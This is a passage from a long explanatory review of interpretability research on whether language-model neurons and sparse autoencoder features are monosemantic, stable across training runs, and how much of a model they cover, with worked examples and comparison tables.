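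Simulation is more demanding because it requires predicting the strength of each activation. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damaged the network's predictions, and then inserted activations that a model had guessed from the neuron's description. This recovered 73% of the restorable damage. If removal raised the loss by 10 units and 8 were restorable, the simulation would have recovered about 5.8. Because the comparison is with a missing neuron, even inserting an average value at the right tokens would recover some of the damage. The test also covers only strong activations, where descriptions work best, and still leaves 27% of the restorable damage unrecovered.

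The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They probably couldn't have done this from a vague description. But an agent needs to find only one kind of text that strongly activates a neuron, so the result doesn't show whether other kinds do too.

### Why were the scores so low in 2023?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had scored the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models.

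Part of the rise must also come from the tests. The 2023 rating by Bricken's team covered the whole range of activations in a one-layer model, whereas the 2026 audits examined a far larger model and gave most weight to strong activations. Nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the rise comes from each difference. Applying the 2023 rubric to neurons in Qwen3-32B would help separate the effect of the test from that of the model.

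*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides independent evidence that earlier descriptions of neurons were incomplete. It examines what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of this neuron does not mention John. In the cases sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is good evidence about neurons' outputs, but it does not show that neurons are monosemantic under a definition based on what makes them fire.

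Some practical results also suggest that neurons are usable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to build a method for tracing circuits. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap steered models about as well with individual neurons' output vectors as with trained methods. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

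Other work still finds neurons that mix several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats many language-model neurons as responding to several distinct patterns. It gets more accurate explanations on three open models by separating the patterns and repeatedly revising the description. Branching meanings would produce the same improvement, so this is not strong evidence against Cammarata. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in the image model AlexNet gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata already attributes messy neurons to old architectures.

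### Replies on sparsity, data and superposition

The most detailed reply so far to the 92.2% figure is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, up from 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

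The share was higher in dense models, which have no experts. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose steeply. The same happened in the other three dense families.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
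| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These results show that a small percentage of active neurons can still amount to hundreds of thousands of activations to read for a single token, even if every one has a clear label. They do not show that any neuron has more than one meaning.

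inneratom-ai also suspects that routers make expert neurons look cleaner than they are. If a router sends an expert only a narrow range of tokens, its neurons can respond only to those. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the tokens in place of the router, so much of the selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai has yet to test it.

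The choice of texts also matters, because an audit of ordinary text would miss a second meaning that appears only on other kinds of input. testingthewaters asks what was in Goodfire's dataset and suggests harder material, including patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, "glitch" tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

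Other researchers doubt that the findings change much. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because a person can label every neuron without knowing how they work together. Cammarata agrees that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

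Neurons could also be clean even if superposition occurs elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the MLPs of a well-trained model close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saves. Compression is also more useful in the residual stream, because every layer writes to it. One method for splitting a network's weights into parts finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. Heavy superposition there should produce more, though the method may miss some. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and SAEs would still be useful on the residual stream.

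### What would settle it?

Branching and arbitrary packing differ in which meanings share a neuron. If meanings branch, two modes of the same neuron should be much more closely related than two modes from different neurons, whereas under arbitrary packing they should be no more closely related. More accurate descriptions or more sparsity measurements will not decide between the two views, because both allow neurons that are sparse and easy to describe.

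Blinded raters could compare real pairs of modes with shuffled pairs, matched for layer and strength and including weak activations. The shuffled pairs are essential because people often see connections that aren't there. If raters found a link in 90% of the real pairs and 85% of the shuffled ones, that would seriously weaken Cammarata's case. A result of 90% and 10% would be hard to explain by arbitrary packing. Training checkpoints could then show whether the offshoots appeared in the order that the links suggest.

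A defender of superposition could instead look for a working version of the circuit that *Zoom In* seemed to show. In such a circuit, a feature would be spread over unrelated neurons, a later neuron would read the combination, and disrupting the pattern would make that later neuron fail. One clear case would show that superposition among neurons occurs, but finding out how often would take a systematic search. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim, which will be much more useful if it includes weak activations and a shuffled control.

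## Does a network have one true set of features?

Researchers can't say they have found 60% of a model's features unless they know what 100% would be. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for base64 text and a larger one has three. Depending on which dictionary is right, either the smaller one is missing most of the base64 features or the larger one includes the same feature three times.

Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, uses the term "canonical set of units" for the full set of features that researchers hope to find. This set would be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its features cannot be broken down further. Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that something like it exists, and that dictionary learning would return it if there were no limit on the dictionary's size.

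### Features that split

Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in their dictionary of 512 features, three in the dictionary of 4,096 and many more in the dictionary of 16,384. Together, the three features covered about the same tokens as the single feature in the smallest dictionary. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The digit feature made the model less likely to predict more digits next, apparently because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third feature seemed arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes to ordinary text. Their first clue was the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

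A feature in a small dictionary can split into several finer features in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. The finer features differ in what they predict, which suggests that the model uses these distinctions. A general feature for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues suggested that the true features form tight clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with fewer, vaguer features. If so, a small dictionary would be a fair summary of a large one, and its exact size would not matter much. However, the features did not form a neat tree, as some both split and merged from one dictionary size to the next.

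The same thing happens in large models. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their dictionary of 1 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. But the larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest one, so the added features were not all finer versions of existing ones.

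Leask tests whether a larger SAE's features are new by moving them into a smaller SAE. If adding a feature improves the smaller SAE's performance, the feature carries new information. Other features can only replace similar ones that the smaller SAE already has. According to Bussmann and colleagues, about a third of the features were new when the dictionary doubled in size, which means that small dictionaries are incomplete. The rest described familiar concepts more sparsely.

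Large dictionaries fail a different test, because many of their features break down into combinations of simpler ones. Leask found this by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites an example in which a feature for Einstein breaks down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This is weaker evidence than the result about small dictionaries, because the model may still use the Einstein direction as a single unit even though it is close to a sum of other directions.

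### A general feature with exceptions

Feature splitting need not mislead anyone. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words that start with a capital L and a lower-case l, and a researcher could use both. Feature absorption, which Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce, is harder to notice because the general feature stays in the dictionary and seems to work.

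Chanin and colleagues studied absorption using first letters, because the right answer is always known. They showed the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the letter from the model's activations. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, one feature seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. Yet it did not fire on "short", and a feature for that specific word fired instead, even though the model can spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly.

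The "short" feature had taken over the main S feature's role of indicating that a word starts with S. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

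The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. A "female" feature can stop firing on "Lily" for the same reason. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the penalty whenever a specific feature occurs only with a general one. In their artificial data, an SAE recovered four independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared when one of the four occurred only alongside another.

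The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed only if all the main features for its letter are inactive and one other feature clearly has the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate rose with both dictionary size and sparsity, varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. The true rates are probably higher, because the definition excludes cases where the main feature is still weakly active or where several features together replace it.

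A list of features would therefore include "starts with S" without showing that it fails on "short". This hardly matters for spelling, but a researcher who relied on a general feature for deception could miss the kinds of deception that have their own features.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Two dictionaries can disagree even when they are the same size. Choosing the right size might solve splitting and absorption, which both depend on it, but would not explain this disagreement. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

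The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to pair features across dictionaries. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. That threshold is not especially strict, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained from different seeds shared only 30%.

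The unshared features were often interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a detection test. Its closest partner in the other dictionary seemed to fire on characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses some features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides the activation space but is not a universal list of the features the model uses.

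The amount of disagreement depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. ReLU SAEs with a similar number of active features had 81% stable features and 0.3% unstable ones, but they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Training a TopK SAE for longer reduced the share of unstable features up to a point, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

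Removing unstable features affected reconstruction and next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Unstable features also fired less often, and more of them responded to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

The unstable features differed between runs, but they spanned largely the same subspace of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those of the run they came from.

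Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They built it from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the directions they learned for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to choose directions within a plane. In GPT-2, the unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions by one measure, and finding such a large region again is less impressive than finding a plane again. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

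Measuring the stability of features can reveal a problem that automated interpretation scores don't. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a random network can score well on automated interpretation. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

### More data, slightly more agreement

More training data might not have helped these SAEs much. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained four types of SAE on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million activations and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction with 5 million activations was already close to that of the 500 million versions, and with 25 million it was closer still. Several other scores barely improved with more data, and absorption did not consistently decrease.

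The features themselves took much longer to stabilize. The researchers used the same test as Paulo and Belrose to count how many features matched the full version for two types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B.

| Training activations | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

An SAE can therefore achieve nearly all of the measured performance with only 2% of the "right" features. The percentages are still rising at 50 million, so more data helps. But 100% may not be the right target, since two fully trained SAEs with different seeds would probably not learn exactly the same features.

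Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the activations converges to the same features as one trained on all of them. But the proof assumes that every optimal solution has the same features, apart from their order. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data will not determine which one an SAE learns.

### The case for atomic features

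In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that we should expect much of this variation if a true list does exist. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of *atomic features*, with only a few active at a time, which is a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. They prove that if the atomic features also occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features on one input.

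They illustrate the idea with words. Someone who looks out of the window every day at a tree by a sidewalk could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The new vocabulary is no smaller than "tree" and "sidewalk", and the descriptions are longer.

Real dictionaries are too small to include every atom. The main result, which the researchers call the recovery principle, says which atoms a small one will still find. A dictionary with *m* features recovers atom *i* if

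*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of inputs that contain the atom, *C* is a constant, and *T*(*m*) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the *m* most common. As the dictionary grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and more atoms pass the test, starting with the most common. The dictionary therefore recovers a growing prefix of the list of atoms, ordered by how common they are.

The guarantee is fairly weak. Suppose an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the hundredth most common atom is 10,000 times rarer than the first. The number of atoms guaranteed then grows with the square root of the dictionary size *m*, so a dictionary 256 times as large is guaranteed to recover only 16 times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the guarantee. The result also requires the right number of active features per input, and it excludes atoms that always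 occur together.

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Many features of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one trained on the same data.
- Dictionaries trained on different data will share many features, namely those that are common in both datasets.
- Large enough dictionaries will recover both general features and the specific ones beneath them, so a general feature lost to splitting should eventually return.

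They tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a computer can compare it with other texts. The SAEs ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. For the first prediction, they checked whether features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in all five larger sizes. About 73% did in one model and 69% in the other. For the second, they compared 16,384-feature dictionaries trained on five different datasets, and pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal components, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

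All the studies below used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, but they compared different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | What differed | What had to match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | Seed | Encoder and decoder, one to one | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Seed | Encoder and decoder, one to one | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Seed | Decoder, in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
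| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 50 million or 500 million activations | Encoder and decoder, one to one | 29% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | Dictionary size, from 4,096 upwards | Decoder, one to one, at every larger size | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | Training data | Decoder, one to one | 26–59% |

The third prediction, that a larger dictionary can repair the damage done by a medium-sized one, is the most surprising. The researchers tested it on first letters, places and biological species, and average recovery was best at the two largest dictionary sizes. One feature for the letter "a" showed the predicted loss and return. The table gives its sensitivity, the share of inputs with each prefix that activated it.

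| Features in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had largely replaced the general feature for "a". Peng and colleagues call such features molecules, because each mixes the direction for "a" with the direction for a particular prefix. The largest dictionary had separate features for "a" and for the specific prefixes.

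But the largest dictionaries also used more active features per input than the smallest, 128 rather than 32. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They accept that splitting may mostly result from allowing too few active features. This is useful for training SAEs, but it makes the return of the "a" feature weaker evidence that size alone helps.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

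Paulo and Belrose write that dictionaries seem to diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues expect them to recover more of the same atoms. Both can be true, because the shared core could keep growing in number while making up a smaller fraction of each dictionary. For example, 73% of a dictionary with 4,096 features is about 3,000 features, which would be 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. The recovery principle allows for this, since the number of atoms it guarantees grows more slowly than the dictionary. A growing core that makes up a smaller fraction of each dictionary also fits the finding that stable features tend to be more common than unstable ones.

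Together, the results are fairly good evidence that some features are not accidents of training, but they provide much less evidence about the rare features, which make up most of a large dictionary. Peng and colleagues treat the features of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms when they identify molecules, but an even larger dictionary might split those features too. They also compared the largest dictionaries of the two embedding models and found about 11,000 features, only 8% of each dictionary, whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. They nevertheless suggest that different models may share one underlying set of atoms.

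The tests also need repeating on other kinds of model. An embedding model outputs one vector that summarises a text, whereas a language model's residual stream changes at every layer and token and has to carry the information that later layers need. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream a natural next step. Even if their theory holds there, it implies only that the number of atoms in a model is probably very large, without giving a figure. Researchers could then be confident that the features found so far are real but still be unable to calculate what fraction of the total they have found.

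### Features that need more than one direction

Counting is harder still if some features are not single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday.

Placing the days of the week on a circle takes two dimensions. If the seven days are equally spaced, each is about 51 degrees from the next. If Monday lies on the horizontal axis at 1, Tuesday and Sunday both have a horizontal coordinate of about 0.62, and they differ only in their vertical coordinate. This arrangement is convenient for arithmetic because moving three days ahead is a turn of about 154 degrees from any starting day. Engels and colleagues found that some models use such circles to work out which day comes a given number of days after another.

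A single SAE feature cannot represent the whole circle, because it has a fixed direction and a strength that is never negative. The SAE could learn seven features, one for each day. Each would be monosemantic, but the fact that the days form a cycle would be found in the angles between the features, not in the list of them. An SAE with fewer features available might use three, with directions 120 degrees apart, each responding to several neighbouring days. Rotating all three by the same angle gives another set that covers the plane, so training with different random seeds could easily produce different features.

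Some representations are curves with no natural division into pieces. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line already contains, and it represents this count as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Each sparse feature the researchers extracted responds to a range of positions, and neighbouring ranges overlap.

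A person could describe each of these features accurately, for example as "about 40 characters into the line". But a larger dictionary could cut the same curve into more pieces, and the curve does not determine the right number. Splitting it further would therefore not get closer to the true features. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs with different seeds may learn different approximations of such shapes using straight directions. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a similar argument by Bhalla and colleagues, that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of SAE features.

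Peng and colleagues think these shapes are compatible with atomic features. They show that a curved shape can appear simply because certain atoms tend to be active together, even if their directions are unrelated. In their dictionaries, small sets of features reproduced the shapes formed by dates and colour codes. But an SAE would also produce a small set of features if it had cut one continuous curve into pieces. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to find out whether later layers use the individual features or the position on the curve.

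## How much of a network do the known features cover?

Researchers have no agreed list of true features, so they measure coverage against other totals, and the results can differ widely. The dictionary of 16 million features that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scores 98.2% on one measure and 10% on another, and both figures are correct because they are shares of different totals.

| Measure | What it is a share of |
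|---|---|
| Variance explained | The variation in the activations at one place in the network |
| Loss recovered | The rise in the model's loss when those activations are set to zero |
| Compute-equivalent loss | The computing power that went into training the original model |
| Concept coverage | A list of concepts that researchers chose |
| Ground-truth recovery | The features that researchers built into artificial data |

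### Rebuilding the activations

The simplest measure compares each activation vector **x** with the SAE's reconstruction **x̂**:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖²) / (average of ‖**x** − **x̄**‖²)

Here **x̄** is the average activation vector, and the fraction is the normalised reconstruction error. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs **x̄** scores zero. The three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on a single layer in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% of that layer's variance unexplained.

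Newer SAEs on smaller models do better. Korznikov and colleagues tested an SAE with 160 active features per token on Gemma 2 2B, and it explained 85% of the variance. But a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values still explained 79%, so a high score does not require well-learned directions.

The measure also weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much the model relies on it. Suppose activations contain two independent features with variances of 9 and 1. A dictionary that misses only the smaller one explains 90% of the variance, even if that feature determines whether the model refuses a request.

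### Predicting text from the reconstruction

To measure what matters for the model's predictions, researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. They usually report the result as a share:

loss recovered = (loss with the layer removed − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the layer removed − original loss)

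Suppose that a model's loss is 3.00 normally, 4.00 when a layer's activations are all set to zero, and 3.21 when they are replaced by their reconstruction from the features. The reconstruction then recovers (4.00 − 3.21) / (4.00 − 3.00), or 79%, of the loss added by removing the layer. Bricken and colleagues reported the same share in 2023 for their dictionary of 4,096 features on a one-layer model.

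Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. It was 32 times as large as their dictionary of 4,096 features, but the unrecovered share fell only from 21% to 5.5%, a factor of about four. They expected this long tail, in which each further gain takes more and more features. Of their open questions, they said they were least able to answer how much of the model their features explain.

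One reason is that a feature counts towards the score whether or not anyone understands it. Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter test, in which a language model predicts each feature's activations from its description and the predictions replace the real values. They estimated that a simple version would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single 4,096-token text, at 2023 prices. Goodfire's 2026 simulation test does something similar for neurons, but only for their strong activations.

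### Why 98.2% can equal 10%

The share of loss recovered also depends on how badly the model predicts when the activations are set to zero. In the one-layer model, attention still works after the MLP activations are zeroed, but zeroing the residual stream of a large model erases everything the earlier layers computed. The predictions then become useless, and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

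Suppose a model's loss is 2.00 normally and 12.00 with the residual stream removed. A reconstruction that raises the loss from 2.00 to 3.00 recovers 90% of the difference, although the model now typically gives the correct token only 37% as much probability as before. Recovering 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18.

Gao and colleagues reported the 98.2% for completeness but prefer to compare the modified model with models that had less training. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small gap in loss can correspond to a large gap in compute. In the example above, if ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 8%, lowering it from 2.18 to 2.00 takes ten times as much compute.

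Average loss can rise only slightly when capability drops a lot, because most tokens are easy enough for much smaller models to predict, such as the end of a common phrase or the closing bracket in a line of code. The tokens that distinguish a strong model, such as the last step of a difficult calculation, make up a small part of the average. The 10% figure is a better guide to the drop in capability, but it does not mean that the dictionary contains 10% of GPT-4's features. It also describes only one dictionary at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network.

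### The unexplained remainder

If an SAE's errors came only from missing features, a large enough dictionary should remove them. Gao and colleagues found that their results fitted a different pattern, with one part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows and another that does not. For *n* features, of which 32 are active at a time, their formula for the normalised error works out at about

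error = 1.49 × *n*^(−0.163) + 0.20

With 16 million features, the first part is about 0.10, for a total of 0.30. Halving the first part would take a dictionary about 70 times as large, and the second part would remain. Allowing 128 active features instead of 32 lowers the second part only to 0.18. The formula is only a fit to the sizes that Gao and colleagues tested and may not hold for much larger dictionaries. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise with no structure.

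Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder using public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the error vector, **x** − **x̂**, for about 247,000 activations and tried to predict it from **x** with a linear formula. The formula explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The squared length of the error was more predictable, with 70% to 95% of its variation explained.

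Features missing from the dictionary should be mostly in the part of the error that can be predicted linearly from **x**. If a dictionary lacks a feature, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its strength. When features are nearly at right angles, the strength is roughly the dot product of **x** with the direction, which a linear formula can compute. The rest of the error, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, probably contains fewer missing features.

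In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, when the number of active features was held fixed. In some other layers it fell somewhat. Engels and colleagues also trained separate SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part did slightly worse. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

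The nonlinear part damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. A more thorough search for active features, using the same dictionary, cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues conclude that there is room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger". Their evidence comes from a limited set of published SAEs, and the claim about very large dictionaries is an extrapolation.

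### Features for particular concepts

None of these measures shows whether a dictionary contains a feature for a given concept. Templeton and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that were most active on the last token. The model then wrote a description of each feature from texts that activate it, and a person judged whether any description identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to. A description that mentioned Feynman as one example of a mid-20th-century physicist did not count, but one that said "especially Richard Feynman" barely counted.

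Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet the largest dictionary, which had 34 million features, covered only about 60% of the boroughs.

Templeton and colleagues then looked at which concepts get a feature. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each they counted how often its name appears in text like the SAE's training data. (The counts are imperfect, since "lead" is also a verb.) Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a feature, while those it rarely mentions did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency needed was similar in all four categories. For each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency of roughly

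1 / (number of alive features)

The measured thresholds were slightly lower than this. The largest dictionary had about 12 million alive features, so its threshold was around one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 80 times rarer and would need a dictionary with about a billion alive features. If 65% of the features died, as they did in the largest dictionary, the dictionary would need almost 3 billion features in total.

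Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule comes from Zipf's law, a pattern in which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as common as the most common one. If SAEs learn concepts in order of frequency, a dictionary ten times as large will reach concepts a tenth as common.

The training data would have to grow as well. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, say 1,000, then a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires a trillion tokens. The 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used would contain it about 40 times.

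A concept with no feature of its own may still be present in the reconstruction, because several general features can encode it together. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. The 60% counts only boroughs with a dedicated feature, and the reconstructions may also contain information about others through such combinations. But someone searching the dictionary for a missing borough would have to know which combination to look for.

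### Two newer concept counts

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) counts how many of 159 labelled classes are covered in AlphaEarth, a model that turns satellite data into vectors. A class counts as covered if at least one feature's activation distinguishes it from the rest with a score of at least 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The SAEs covered between 111 and 146 classes, fewer than the original coordinates of the vectors (151) or principal components (153).

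A polysemantic coordinate can count towards many classes at once on this test, so coverage does not depend on each coordinate having one meaning. The threshold of 0.60 is also low. A dictionary could become more monosemantic while its coverage fell, so monosemanticity and coverage need separate scores.

Large dictionaries have an advantage in such tests because some of their many features will match a concept by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. After this correction, larger dictionaries did not always score higher. In one test on labelled images, the score of a BatchTopK SAE peaked at 512 features and then declined. Rare concepts were again a problem. For example, none of the four images retrieved as examples of birds with purple underparts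 showed such a bird.

### Tests with a known answer

Board games offer a more complete list of concepts than ordinary language does. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves alone. Earlier work had shown that these models still keep track of the board internally. Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which gives 768 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a white knight is on f3. Othello has 128 such properties.

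Karvonen and colleagues measure coverage by finding the feature that best detects each property and averaging these features' F1 scores. Their other measure, board reconstruction, can use several features for each property. It selects every feature for which the property holds at least 95% of the time the feature is active, and predicts that the property holds if any of them is active. The table gives the best results for each method.

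| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes trained on the labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes show that almost all of this information is in the activations and is easy to read. The typical SAE feature only partly matches a property, but the features together recover most of the board. Suppose a feature fires only when there is a knight on f3, but in just 30% of those positions. Its F1 score is 0.46. Four such features could together catch every case, so reconstruction would be perfect while coverage stayed at 0.46. The New York example works the same way.

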